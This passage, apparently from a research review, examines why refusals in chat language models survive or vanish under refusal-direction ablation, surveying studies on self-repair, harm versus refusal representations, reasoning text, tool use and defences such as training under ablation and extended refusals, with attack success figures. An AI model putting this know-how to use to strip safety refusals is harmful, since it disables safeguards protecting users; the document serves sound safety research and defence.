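The refusal score comes from the model's raw output scores, and a lower value means the model is further from refusing. The replies that the phrase search had counted as refusals turned out, when read, to be compliant answers containing words such as "illegally" or "cannot".

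The equal success rates show that one well-chosen vector, used at every layer, is enough to stop Llama-3.1-8B's refusals, however much the refusal direction changes between layers.

We can't conclude from the success rates that the three ablations are equally strong, because the rates are near their ceiling: once nearly every refusal is gone, a stronger ablation has nothing left to improve. The sample is also small, and 97 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 92 and 99 per cent. The refusal scores have no such ceiling, and they do differ. Using each layer's own vector left the model 2.7 points closer to refusing than using one vector throughout. We would expect the opposite if the direction's change between layers were the main obstacle. The single vector may have done better because it was picked as the best in a search, while most of the per-layer vectors were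 not.

The null result comes from a model with almost no residual refusal, so it can't rule out that turning between layers matters in models that keep refusing, such as Olmo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B. The 2.7-point difference had no visible effect here, but it might change many replies in a model with a larger margin.

The author also concludes that refusal is redundant across layers, because ablating every layer except the most effective one worked as well as ablating them all. But skipping one layer should make little difference even if refusal depends on a single signal with no backup. The residual stream carries a signal from one layer to the next, so ablation at the layer before the skipped one has already removed most of it, and ablation at the layer after removes whatever gets through.

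Wollschläger and colleagues report a null result from a test that left more room for improvement. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating one mean difference raised attack success on JailbreakBench to only 78.6 per cent. Combining mean differences from several layers brought no further gain, although combining four independent directions did, so there were still refusals that other directions could remove. This counts against the refusal direction changing between layers in this model. However, the paper reports the null result in one sentence without figures, and a similar combination brought some gain in Llama-3.2-1B.

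### How many layers the ablation has to cover

If only a few layers read the refusal direction, a single vector only has to match the direction at those layers, however much it changes elsewhere. In the comments on the 2024 post that previewed the original paper, Arditi reported that ablating the direction at two or three middle layers can work as well as ablating it at every layer. Arditi took this as a sign that the model reads the direction in one local region.

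A reader who repeated the experiment on first-generation Qwen and Qwen2.5 models got a different result. The reader ablated the direction over a range of layers centred on the one that supplied the vector. Ablating at one to three layers had only a minimal effect, and matching the effect of ablating at every layer took seven or more.

In reply, Arditi ablated the direction in Qwen 1.8B from a starting layer through the end of the network, and varied the starting layer. The choice of starting layer mattered only within a short stretch, and ablating at just the four layers in that stretch worked about as well as ablating at every layer. The layer that gives the best estimate of the direction may not be the layer that uses it, so a range centred on the estimation layer could miss the layer that matters unless the range is wide. This would reconcile the two results, but neither commenter confirmed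 it, and some of the reader's models differed from Arditi's.

In Arditi's test on Qwen 1.8B, the layers after the ablated stretch could still write the refusal direction back into the residual stream, but the model stopped refusing anyway. Any self-repair by those layers was therefore too weak to restore refusal.

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) measured how much the later layers can contribute to refusal. On 64 harmful prompts, the average log-odds of refusal (zero means even odds) were 4.94 in the normal model. Removing the refusal direction from a single middle layer lowered them to −4.06, and removing it from every layer lowered them to −12.64. The gap of 8.6 may come partly from later layers writing the direction again, but they may write just as much of it in a normal run. This counts as repair only if they write more of it after the ablation than before.

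### The hydra effect

The idea that later layers of a language model compensate when an earlier one is disrupted comes from work on factual recall. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player is known for. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's original answer.

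When an attention layer was removed, a later one often contributed more, as if compensating for the loss. Some late MLP layers, which normally make the model's top answer less likely, had less of this effect. In the middle of the network, where the effects were strongest, these two changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

If later layers make up for most of what an ablation removes, the model could still refuse. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal margin is above zero, the margin starts at 5, and the ablated component contributes 8 of it. Without compensation, the margin falls to −3 and the model answers. If later layers make up 70 per cent of the loss, the margin falls by only 2.4, to 2.6, and the model still refuses.

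But removing a layer's output is different from removing a direction. Because Arditi and colleagues ablate $r$ at every layer, the model can compensate only through a direction other than $r$. Edits that leave some layers or matrices unchanged, such as those of Young and of Hadetskyi and colleagues, also allow compensation along $r$ itself. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the hydra effect occurs for features as well as for layers, and the effect for features is the one that matters for refusal.

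#### Repair or a standing counterweight

"Repair" suggests that something switches on after the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing does. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of a signal gradually, with 1 for the normal model and 0 for the signal removed, and found that the contribution of a component further on follows a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

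A component with a negative $\gamma$ counteracts the signal. If its own contribution is 1 and $\gamma$ is −3, it contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in the normal model, where it opposes the behaviour. Removing the signal changes its contribution to 1. An experimenter who compares only these two values would think the component had started compensating for the removal, even though $\gamma$ never changed.

The linear relationship held for 68 of the 81 components tested in four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 52 of those 68 compensated for the change. The models' weights partly predicted how strongly each of the 52 compensated. The tests only involved judging statements true or false, so it is unknown whether components also compensate when a refusal direction is removed. If they do, an experimenter could estimate before removing the direction how much of the lost refusal a model will restore.

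Components might also change after an ablation just because the network is disturbed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) controlled for this by removing other sets of components that did equal damage. Removing the right set identified the known backups almost perfectly (0.94, where 0.5 is chance), while removing the equally damaging sets scored 0.40. The backups therefore responded to which components were removed, not just to the amount of damage.

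### Refusal features that stay silent until others are gone

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for the same effect in refusal. They used sparse autoencoders to break the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B into features. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they took the features most aligned with the refusal direction and tried to narrow them down to a smaller set whose removal made the model comply. They succeeded for 33 per cent of the prompts in Gemma and 70 per cent in Llama.

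Many of the selected features (1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma and 77 of 110 in Llama) were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter. When Prakash and colleagues left these inactive features out of the ablation, the number of prompts on which it succeeded fell from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama, even though ablating an inactive feature should do nothing. They concluded that these features are dormant backups, which switch on once the active ones are removed.

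The drop in successes is good evidence that something in these models responds to the removal and helps to preserve refusal. It is less clear that the dormant features detect harm in place of the removed direction. In Llama, 74 per cent of them became active on the template's special tokens, nearly all on the marker that opens the text. The model reads from left to right, so a feature that becomes active at that marker can't be responding to a harmful request that comes later, though it may still influence the reply. In Gemma, the dormant features became active on a wider range of tokens.

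When Prakash and colleagues forced the dormant features alone to high values on harmless questions, Gemma called meditation harmful or refused to discuss it, but Llama only produced odd sentences containing the word "no".

As a control, Prakash and colleagues removed the same number of random active features. Llama then complied with none of the prompts and Gemma with five, so the selected features do matter for refusal. The control doesn't show whether random removals would also activate the dormant features, a comparison that *Conditional Co-Ablation* made for its backups. The features may also depend on the autoencoder's random start, since Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained from different starts share only about 30 per cent of their features.

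Dormant features don't readily explain refusals that survive directional ablation. Prakash and colleagues chose candidate features that align with the refusal direction, so ablating that direction at every layer would also remove part of the dormant features' output. In both of these models, other experimenters stopped most refusals by ablating one direction, so any repair that takes place is too weak to preserve most refusals.

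### Which resistant models anyone has tested

Nobody has tested for self-repair in a chat model that still refuses often after single-direction ablation. Young names it as a possible cause, since a model that compensates more strongly would still refuse more often after the same edit. However, Young did not measure it in any of the ten models.

The closest evidence on compensation comes from *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026), which identified the components that carry most of the effect of steering against refusal in four models, then steered through the remaining components alone. Attack success was 1.6 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 3.3 per cent in Phi-4 Mini, but 17.8 per cent in Mistral Small 3.2 and 34.6 per cent in Qwen3-4B. Refusal therefore seems to be more redundant in the last two. Yet Mistral Small 3.2 had the second-lowest residual refusal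 in Young's comparison, so this kind of redundancy doesn't necessarily make refusal hard to remove. The experiment didn't measure whether any component became more active after the others were gone.

The only direct evidence about turning in models that kept most of their refusals is the informal work on Llama-3.2, mainly the 1B model, and other studies dispute that those models are resistant. Young's variant edit, which could use a different direction for each layer, provides an indirect test. On Olmo-3.1-32B, it left barely fewer refusals than the difference-in-means edit, which gives no evidence that turning explains the refusals in that model. On Qwen3.8-27B, it removed most of the refusals that the difference-in-means edit had left. Turning could account for some of that improvement, but the variant also estimates directions and changes weights differently. Young also cites a 7-billion-parameter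 model in which extra safety training moved the refusal representation to an earlier layer, but no one has compared the layers of an older and a newer release to see whether developers' own training does the same.

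## Refusal carried outside the removed direction

Ablation can also leave refusals in place because some signal other than the removed direction leads the model to refuse. Suppose the refusal margin is the sum of two parts,

$$m = a + b,$$

where $a$ depends on the component along $r$ and $b$ does not. Ablation takes away $a$, and the model still refuses if $b$ alone is above zero.

If a model has several refusal directions, the ones that remain contribute to $b$. But $b$ could also come from the model's recognition that a request is harmful, from its written reasoning, or from the way the request arrives. These sources can explain surviving refusals only if they affect refusal without going through $r$. If recognising harm leads to refusal only by raising the component along $r$, its effect belongs to $a$, and ablation removes it. Showing that a model represents harm along another direction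 therefore doesn't establish that this representation contributes to $b$.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a difference between harmful and harmless prompts could reflect either the harm or the refusal. To tell these apart, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful instructions that Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B or Qwen2-7B answered and harmless ones that the model refused. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused to explain the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company.

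At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped mainly by harm, so those for a harmful instruction resembled those for other harmful ones even if the model answered it. At the last template token before the reply, activations grouped by refusal, so those for harmless instructions that the model refused resembled those for refused harmful ones.

Experimenters usually estimate the refusal direction at the template tokens after the instruction, but most refusals don't need those tokens. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, refusal of harmful requests fell from 100 to 85 per cent in Llama-2, from 98 to 81 per cent in Qwen2 and from 96 to 59 per cent in Llama-3.

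#### The steering tests

Zhao and colleagues estimated a harm direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template, both as differences in means. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless instructions. In Llama-3, the refusal rate reached 94 per cent with the harm direction and 100 per cent with the refusal direction. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harm direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

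Both directions can cause refusals, so refusals alone don't show what each direction represents. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model after each instruction whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise, so it had to use a word of agreement, rather than refusal, when it judged a request harmful.

Adding the harm direction to harmless instructions changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". On harmful instructions, subtracting the harm direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The harm direction therefore changes how the model judges the request, while the refusal direction mostly changes whether the reply sounds like a refusal.

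However, some of the contrast could come from where Zhao and colleagues applied each direction. They applied the harm direction only to the tokens before the added question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they applied it to the whole input.

The steering result has held up in one of two later tests. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding a harm direction reversed 33 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements. It also seemed to reverse 23 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's, but in a stricter test that compared the harm direction with a random direction of the same size, it reversed none and pushed the replies towards "safe".

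#### What a low cosine shows

Zhao and colleagues also cite the low cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions, about 0.1 in Llama-2. Reblitz-Richardson reports 0.16 for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found a weak similarity in longer conversations and called the two representations partially distinct.

Zhao and colleagues derived both directions mainly from the same sets of prompts but at different tokens, so a low cosine could mean that a model encodes the same information differently at different tokens. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues measured harm and refusal directions at the same token, the last one before the reply. The two were closely aligned there, with cosines 76 to 97 per cent of the highest value that noise in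 the estimates allowed.

The choice of prompts can also lower the cosine. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) withdraws an earlier suggestion that refusal depends on something other than harm. That suggestion was based on a cosine of about 0.1 on XSTest, where refusals of alarming but harmless prompts had shifted the refusal direction. In a new test on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 120 prompts of each type, removing the alarming words from harmful prompts left the refusal rate at 100 per cent and a measure of represented harm almost unchanged. Harm was the main influence on refusal in that model, although alarming words had a smaller effect of their own.

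#### Whether harm can cause refusal without the refusal direction

Even if a model represents harm and refusal separately, ablating the refusal direction will stop refusals as long as the harm representation acts through that direction. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features that mattered most for refusal in each of seven categories of harm. They labelled the features common to all seven categories as refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and the rest as harm features.

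Suppressing the harm features lowered the activity of the refusal features by 48 per cent in Gemma and 51 per cent in Llama. Suppressing a hundred times as many random features lowered it by only 5 per cent in Gemma and 19 per cent in Llama. Recognition of harm therefore contributes to refusal in both models.

Yeo and colleagues also suppressed the harm features and the refusal features separately, each time holding the other group at its normal values. Suppressing only the refusal features produced many harmful answers, so an intact harm signal was often not enough to keep the model refusing. Suppressing only the harm features had little effect in Llama, as expected if they work mainly through the refusal features. It had more effect in Gemma, where the researchers suggest that some harm features may influence refusal directly.

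The Gemma result comes closest here to evidence of a route that bypasses the refusal features, but it doesn't show that such a route would bypass the refusal direction. Yeo and colleagues considered only features that align closely with that direction, so ablating the direction would also remove part of the harm features' output. The labels are uncertain too, because they depend on how many categories share a feature, not on what the feature represents.

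Other results show that models can recognise harm without refusing. Zhao and colleagues trained models on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful instructions. The models began to answer such instructions, but their activations at the end of each instruction still grouped with those for harmful requests. In OLMo-3 7B, as described earlier, ablation ended the refusals and left the model's moral judgements almost unchanged.

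These findings count against harm recognition as a general explanation for surviving refusals, but they come from models that don't resist ablation. A more direct test would add the harm direction to harmless requests while ablating the refusal direction. If the model still began to refuse, harm recognition could cause refusal without the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues steered along the two directions separately, so their results can't show whether this happens, and they caution that those results may not extend beyond models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

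### Written reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer. A refusal can persist in that text, because ablation changes the model's activations but not the tokens it has already written. Those tokens are part of the input for everything the model writes next, so if the reasoning has concluded that a request is illegal, the model processes that conclusion again as it writes the answer.

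The text can then lead to a refusal in two ways. Later layers may use it to rebuild the signal along $r$, or the model may continue in a way that is consistent with the text so far. Ablation at every layer and token blocks only the first. The default system prompt that kept edited Llama-2 models mostly safe may have worked similarly, since the edit leaves that text unchanged too.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models. When they held the reasoning text fixed, a model's decision to refuse or answer varied much less between runs, so much of the decision depends on that text. Ablating refusal directions increased the number of harmful answers, but less reliably than in models without written reasoning, and it noticeably reduced the reasoning models' general abilities.

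#### Steering with the text fixed, absent or regenerated

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the influence of the text from that of the activations in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used 100 harmful JailbreakBench instructions that the model normally refused, and steered against refusal by subtracting a difference-in-means direction from the activations.

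| Steering | Reasoning text | Still refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 100 |
| Against refusal | Original, held fixed | 57–61 |
| Against refusal | Absent | 30 |
| Against refusal | Regenerated | 6 |

The range in the second row covers two refusal directions, one from the end of the instruction and one from the end of the reasoning. The other steered conditions used the direction from the end of the instruction, which left 61 per cent of refusals in place with the original text.

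Changing the text without steering also lowered refusal, to 52 per cent. Yang and colleagues conclude that activations and text jointly control refusal, and that the original reasoning counteracts the steering.

"Actively" claims more than the experiment shows. The original text existed before the steering began, so it can't have been a response to it, as self-repair would be. The figures also fit a simpler account in which the two influences add up. With steering, changing the text raised the odds of an answer from 39:61 to 94:6, a factor of about 25. Without steering, the odds with the changed text were 48:52. Dividing these by 25 gives a predicted compliance rate of about 4 per cent with neither change, close to the observed rate of zero. (The observed rate had to be zero, because Yang and colleagues chose instructions that the model refused.)

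The evidence comes from one model, and each rate is the best result from a scan over layers. The judge, a Llama Guard model, matched human labels on 86 per cent of 50 replies, compared with 68 per cent for a phrase search. Yang and colleagues read some of the reasoning and found ethical arguments in the original text that were missing after steering, but they did not test whether those arguments caused the refusals.

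#### Why steering results may not carry over to ablation

Steering subtracts a fixed amount of a direction, while ablation removes the whole component along it. If two requests have components of 10 and 3 along $r$, subtracting 6 leaves 4 and −3, whereas ablation sets both to zero. Steering can therefore miss some refusals that ablation would stop, and vice versa. Yang and colleagues also steered at only one layer at a time, so later layers could have rebuilt the signal from the text. If they had ablated the direction at every layer, fewer refusals might have survived with the original text in place.

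The fixed-text condition also differs from an ordinary ablation test, in which the model writes its reasoning with the ablation already in effect, so the altered activations affect the text. The closest condition in the table is the one with regenerated text, where only 6 per cent of the refusals survived. This suggests that the reasoning depends heavily on the same direction and is not a fully independent source of refusal.

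Yamaguchi and colleagues' results suggest that more refusal remains after the direction is removed, and they are more relevant because they come from actual ablation. The direction they removed may have been a poor estimate, or the ablated models may still have reasoned their way to refusals. Telling which would require checking whether the models already argue for refusing in the reasoning they write under ablation.

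### Requests that arrive through tools

Models increasingly act through tools, for instance to send an email or query a database. Rodríguez and colleagues tested eight models on harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test of harmful behaviour by models with tools. They gave each model the same tasks in two forms, one with no tools, where it had to reply in prose, and one with tools for the task and an instruction to use them. They switched off the models' reasoning modes where possible.

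| Model | Harmful, conversation: refused (%) | Harmful, tools: refused (%) | Benign, conversation: refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 53.7 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 29.5 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 9.6 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 60.7 | 25.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 45.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 78.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 67.3 | 33.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 79.4 | 61.3 |

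Each figure in the last column totals the types of refusal that Rodríguez and colleagues report separately, excluding replies that cited only a lack of tools.

All eight models refused less often with tools. Part of the drop appeared when the tools were visible but the instructions still asked for a reply in prose. With tools present, a harm direction estimated from conversations still separated harmful from benign tasks, though usually a little less well, so the models still represented harm.

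Rodríguez and colleagues then ablated refusal directions at increasing strengths, using only requests that a model had refused both in conversation and with tools. They left out Llama-3.1-8B because it refused so few requests with tools. In every other model where ablation eventually stopped both kinds of refusal, it stopped refusals of tool requests at a lower strength. Refusals in conversation often persisted at every strength that left the model able to handle benign tasks.

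#### Three explanations for the difference

A separate refusal signal for conversational requests could produce this result, and there is some evidence for one. The researchers could estimate both a tool and a conversational refusal direction only in Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, because the other six models almost never complied in conversation. In the late layers of these two models, the cosine $c$ between the directions was at most about 0.40 and 0.25, respectively. Ablating the tool direction removes a fraction $c^2$ of a signal along the conversational direction, so at least about 84 and 94 per cent would remain.

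But this also means the ablation may have removed the wrong vector for conversations. One of the two directions Rodríguez and colleagues ablated came from tool requests alone. The other was meant to be neutral between conversations and tool requests, but for most models, nearly all the compliance examples used to estimate it came from tool requests. Removing an equally well-estimated direction for conversations might have ended refusals in them too. Rodríguez and colleagues treat the ablation result as only suggestive.

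A difference in refusal margins would produce the same effect even without a separate signal. At the same level of represented harm, the models refused far more often in conversation than with tools, so conversational refusals may start further above the threshold. The gap was largest for the third of tasks with the lowest represented harm, where refusal rates differed by 43 to 98 percentage points.

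An attack that changed the wording of the prompts supports this explanation. In all seven models tested, which excluded gpt-oss-20b, it broke refusals of tool requests more often than refusals in conversation. In Llama-3.1-70B, it broke every refusal of a tool request and none in conversation. The test used only 8 to 12 requests per model, and the attack aimed for a different output in tool requests than in conversation. But because the attack used no refusal direction, a poor match between the ablated direction and the conversations can't explain the result.

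Some of the conversational refusals may also have had little to do with harm. The models refused between 23 and 61 per cent of benign tasks in conversation, and some of those replies cited a lack of tools. Joad and colleagues found that models often still refuse requests beyond their abilities after a safety direction is ablated. The same could have happened here with harmful tasks that the models had no tools for.

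### The refusals in Young's comparison

Young compared older and newer models with any reasoning mode switched off, and tested only single replies to chat requests. So neither written reasoning nor a difference between conversation and tool use can explain the refusals that remained.

If refusals of tool requests are generally easier to remove than refusals in chat, a residual refusal rate measured in chat will overstate how often the same edited model refuses when it has tools. Rodríguez and colleagues tested Gemma-4-31B both in chat and with tools, but they used a different ablation from Young's, so there is still no tool-use figure to match Young's chat figure for that model.

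Harm recognition may still be a source of the refusals in Young's comparison. It does not require reasoning or tools, and a model could in principle have learned to refuse when it recognizes harm, without using the removed direction. But the studies that separate harm recognition from refusal mostly found that it acts through the refusal signal or fails to cause refusal without that signal. None of them examined a model that kept most of its refusals after ablation.

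## Safety training that makes refusal survive ablation

An experimenter can test whether a type of safety training makes refusal survive ablation by taking one model, changing only that part of its training, and ablating the refusal direction before and after. Comparing released models can't isolate the cause because they differ in so many ways. The best designs add a control, a copy of the model trained on the same refusals without the ingredient under test, because extra refusal training of any kind might make refusals harder to remove. These experiments show what can make refusal survive, but not why it survives in a particular released model.

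### The labels in the original study

Arditi and colleagues labelled each of their five model families by type of safety training. They described Qwen and Yi as "aligned by fine-tuning" on example answers, and Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 as "aligned by preference optimisation", which trains a model towards the answers that people or other models prefer.

These labels don't predict which models resist. Ablation lowered refusal in every family, and Llama-3 8B, which has the preference label, almost completely stopped using refusal phrases. On HarmBench without a system prompt, the Llama-2 models had attack success rates both above and below those of the Qwen models. That test also included only one family per label, so any gap could come from another difference between Llama-2 and Qwen.

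A label of this kind also gives little information about what training does inside the network. Young cites work on two changes that sound shallow. In one, preference optimisation taught a model to bypass its toxic capability but left the capability in place. In the other, safety fine-tuning changed the MLP weights only minimally.

### Training a model to refuse without the direction

Ordinary refusal training gives a model little reason to build a backup. Take the refusal margin $m = a + b$ again, where $a$ depends on the refusal direction and $b$ does not, and suppose that the model refuses with probability $1/(1+e^{-m})$. The pressure that training puts on the margin is then proportional to the probability of not refusing,

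$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

If $a = 8$ and $b = 0$, the pressure is about 0.0003, so training hardly changes $b$. If the experimenter ablates the direction during training, $a$ becomes 0 and the pressure rises to 0.5, roughly 1,500 times as much. The model can then lower its training loss only by learning to refuse without that direction.

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, applied this idea to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals, 5,000 harmless conversations and 150 requests that only sound harmful. On some of the harmful requests, they removed each layer's difference-in-means direction while the model learned to refuse, and they re-estimated the directions as the model changed. They mainly wanted to protect models from jailbreak prompts. They had found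 that four kinds of jailbreak all push activations away from the refusal direction, and that restoring the normal component along it disabled the attacks.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, used a fixed direction instead. They found it in the original model using Arditi and colleagues' search method, then removed it at random layers and token positions during training. Their training data also included replies that opened with harmful text, so that the model would learn to break off and refuse.

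Both groups then ablated refusal directions in the finished models and measured attack success. The controls in the table were trained on the same refusal data but without ablation. Xie and colleagues' control also left out the harmful openings.

| Study | Model | Original (%) | Control (%) | Trained under ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
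| Yu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma-7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 92.5 | 83.5 | 0.2 |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 90.4 | 73.3 | 36.9 |
| Xie and colleagues | Gemma-7B | 78.9 | 77.5 | 0.0 |

In all six comparisons, training under ablation protected the model much better than training on the same refusal data without ablation. The controls matter most for Gemma-7B in Yu and colleagues' work, because ordinary refusal training already halved attack success there.

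The models give a few of these harmful answers even without ablation. In the models that Yu and colleagues trained under ablation, removing the refusal directions raised attack success by 2.8 points in Llama-3, 15.3 in Mistral and 13.6 in Gemma. In the original models, the same removal raised it by 42.9, 44.5 and 64.1 points, respectively.

Xie and colleagues report that their method lowers attack success by about 95 per cent, but that figure combines six kinds of attack. For ablation alone, the reduction was almost total in Llama-3 and Gemma but only 59 per cent in Llama-2. They give no figure for ablating Mistral's own direction. The paper gives two attack success rates for Llama-3 in what seems to be the same setting, 0.2 per cent in the main comparison and 3.3 per cent in another table.

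Examples from Yu and colleagues show that at least some of the harmless answers under ablation are real refusals. When asked how to steal an identity, the trained Llama-3 under ablation opened with a jaunty remark, as the original model did, and then declined. Ablation still changed how the reply began, but the trained model's refusal no longer depended on the opening.

A general tendency to refuse doesn't explain the protection either. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the Llama-3 control refused 39.5 per cent of a set of harmless but alarming prompts, yet it still gave harmful answers 83.5 per cent of the time after ablation. The version trained under ablation refused fewer of those harmless prompts (29.0 per cent) and gave almost no harmful answers after ablation.

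#### Why the two studies disagree about re-estimated directions

Xie and colleagues also tried re-estimating the refusal direction during training, as Yu and colleagues had done. Under ablation, attack success on Llama-3-8B was 75.8 per cent, not much lower than for the control. Yu and colleagues had reported 10.4 per cent for the same base model.

Differences between the ablation tests probably explain much of this gap. Yu and colleagues removed each layer's own mean difference, without searching for the most effective vector, and set the component to its average on harmless prompts instead of to zero. Zeroing it had noticeably degraded the models in early trials, which fits the affine account of refusal. Their test got harmful answers from the original Llama-3-8B only 53.3 per cent of the time, compared with 92.5 per cent in the test by Xie and colleagues. Both groups also tested a Llama-3-8B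 that had gone through latent adversarial training, which disturbs the residual stream during training to provoke harmful answers. Attack success on that model was 45.0 per cent in Yu and colleagues' test and 91.0 per cent in Xie and colleagues' test.

A model trained with Yu and colleagues' method may therefore have learned to refuse without the vectors removed in training, but still depend on a direction that a search would find. This is a guess, because the prompts, judges and training data also differed, but I would treat the 10.4 per cent as a result about only one kind of ablation.

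### Refusal that moves to a new direction

A model trained to refuse without one direction could start using another. Xie and colleagues found that this happens in Llama-3-8B. They varied $p$, the probability of removing the direction at any given layer and, within that layer, at any given token. They tested each trained model twice, once by ablating the original model's refusal direction and once by ablating a new direction estimated from the trained model.

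| $p$ | Attack success, original direction (%) | Attack success, fresh direction (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

At $p = 0.3$, ablating the original direction had nearly stopped working, but ablating the fresh one still produced harmful answers to almost three quarters of the requests. Most refusals in that model still depended on a single direction, but that direction had changed. From $p = 0.5$ upwards, neither ablation worked. Llama-2-7B seems to fall between these two results, since after training, ablating its original direction produced no harmful answers, while ablating a fresh one produced harmful answers to 36.9 per cent of requests.

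The change in Llama-3 between 0.3 and 0.5 is less clear. The model may have begun to spread refusal over several directions, or it may still use one that the search misses. Xie and colleagues tried three other ways to construct a refusal direction, two based on the work of Wollschläger and colleagues. With these directions, the original model gave harmful answers to between 46.8 and 90.6 per cent of requests, and the trained model to at most 1.3 per cent. This makes a single missed direction less likely, but it doesn't show how many directions the trained model uses.

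Circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own activations when it starts to produce harmful content, gave the opposite pattern in Llama-3-8B. Ablating a refusal direction newly estimated from the defended model produced only 1.2 per cent harmful answers, while ablating the original model's direction produced 48.0 per cent. Testing only the new direction would have made the model look almost immune, mostly because that direction was a poor estimate. The model's safety still depended heavily on the original direction.

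Developers can deliberately make ablation less effective. Young cites *Decoy Direction Optimization* by Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), a defence that plants misleading directions in the model so that the refusal direction is estimated wrongly. It cut the success rate of one weight edit on Llama-3-8B from 88.7 to 18 per cent.

### Refusals that explain themselves

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) changed the wording of refusals without modifying activations during training. They suspected that ablation works because chat models refuse in short, formulaic sentences, which would concentrate the refusal signal. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines explicitly, and then explains the ethical reason.

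They fine-tuned three models on these refusals together with 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers. Then they estimated new refusal directions in each model, applied the weight edit, and tested the edited models on 550 harmful questions.

| Model | Original, before → after edit (% refused) | Extended refusals, before → after edit (% refused) | Coherent replies after edit, extended refusals (%) |
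|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 92.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 90.9 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 96.7 | 96.2 |

Ablation lowered the refusal rate by 78 to 80 points in the original models and by at most 9.1 points in the retrained ones. Qwen2.5-3B is the clearest case, because ablation hardly affected its coherence or its score on a general knowledge test. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, ablation lowered that score by more than 5 points and nearly doubled the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text), so some of its remaining "refusals" may result from damage to the model.

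The scoring may also overstate how well the method preserves refusal. The judge classified replies as safe or unsafe, and a second judge, Llama Guard 3, gave similar rates of 89.3 to 94.6 per cent. But these models have learned to open with a harmless overview. If the edit removed the explicit refusal and left the overview, both judges would probably still classify the reply as safe. The figures are therefore strong evidence that the edited models gave few harmful answers, but weaker evidence that they still refused.

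Abu Shairah and colleagues report no control model trained on short refusals to the same prompts, but controls from Xie and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. Llama-2-7B with extra training on ordinary refusals still gave harmful answers to 73.3 per cent of requests under ablation, so more refusal data is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Training models to refuse after a harmful opening didn't protect them either, and attacks succeeded 77 to 81 per cent of the time. This is evidence against the idea that extended refusals survive merely because the refusal comes later in the reply.

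#### Whether the signal is spread out

Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that the longer refusals spread the safety signal over many dimensions. They base this on the distance between the average final-layer activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Removing the refusal direction shortened that distance by 38 per cent in the original Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 13 per cent in the retrained version. The other two models showed a similar contrast.

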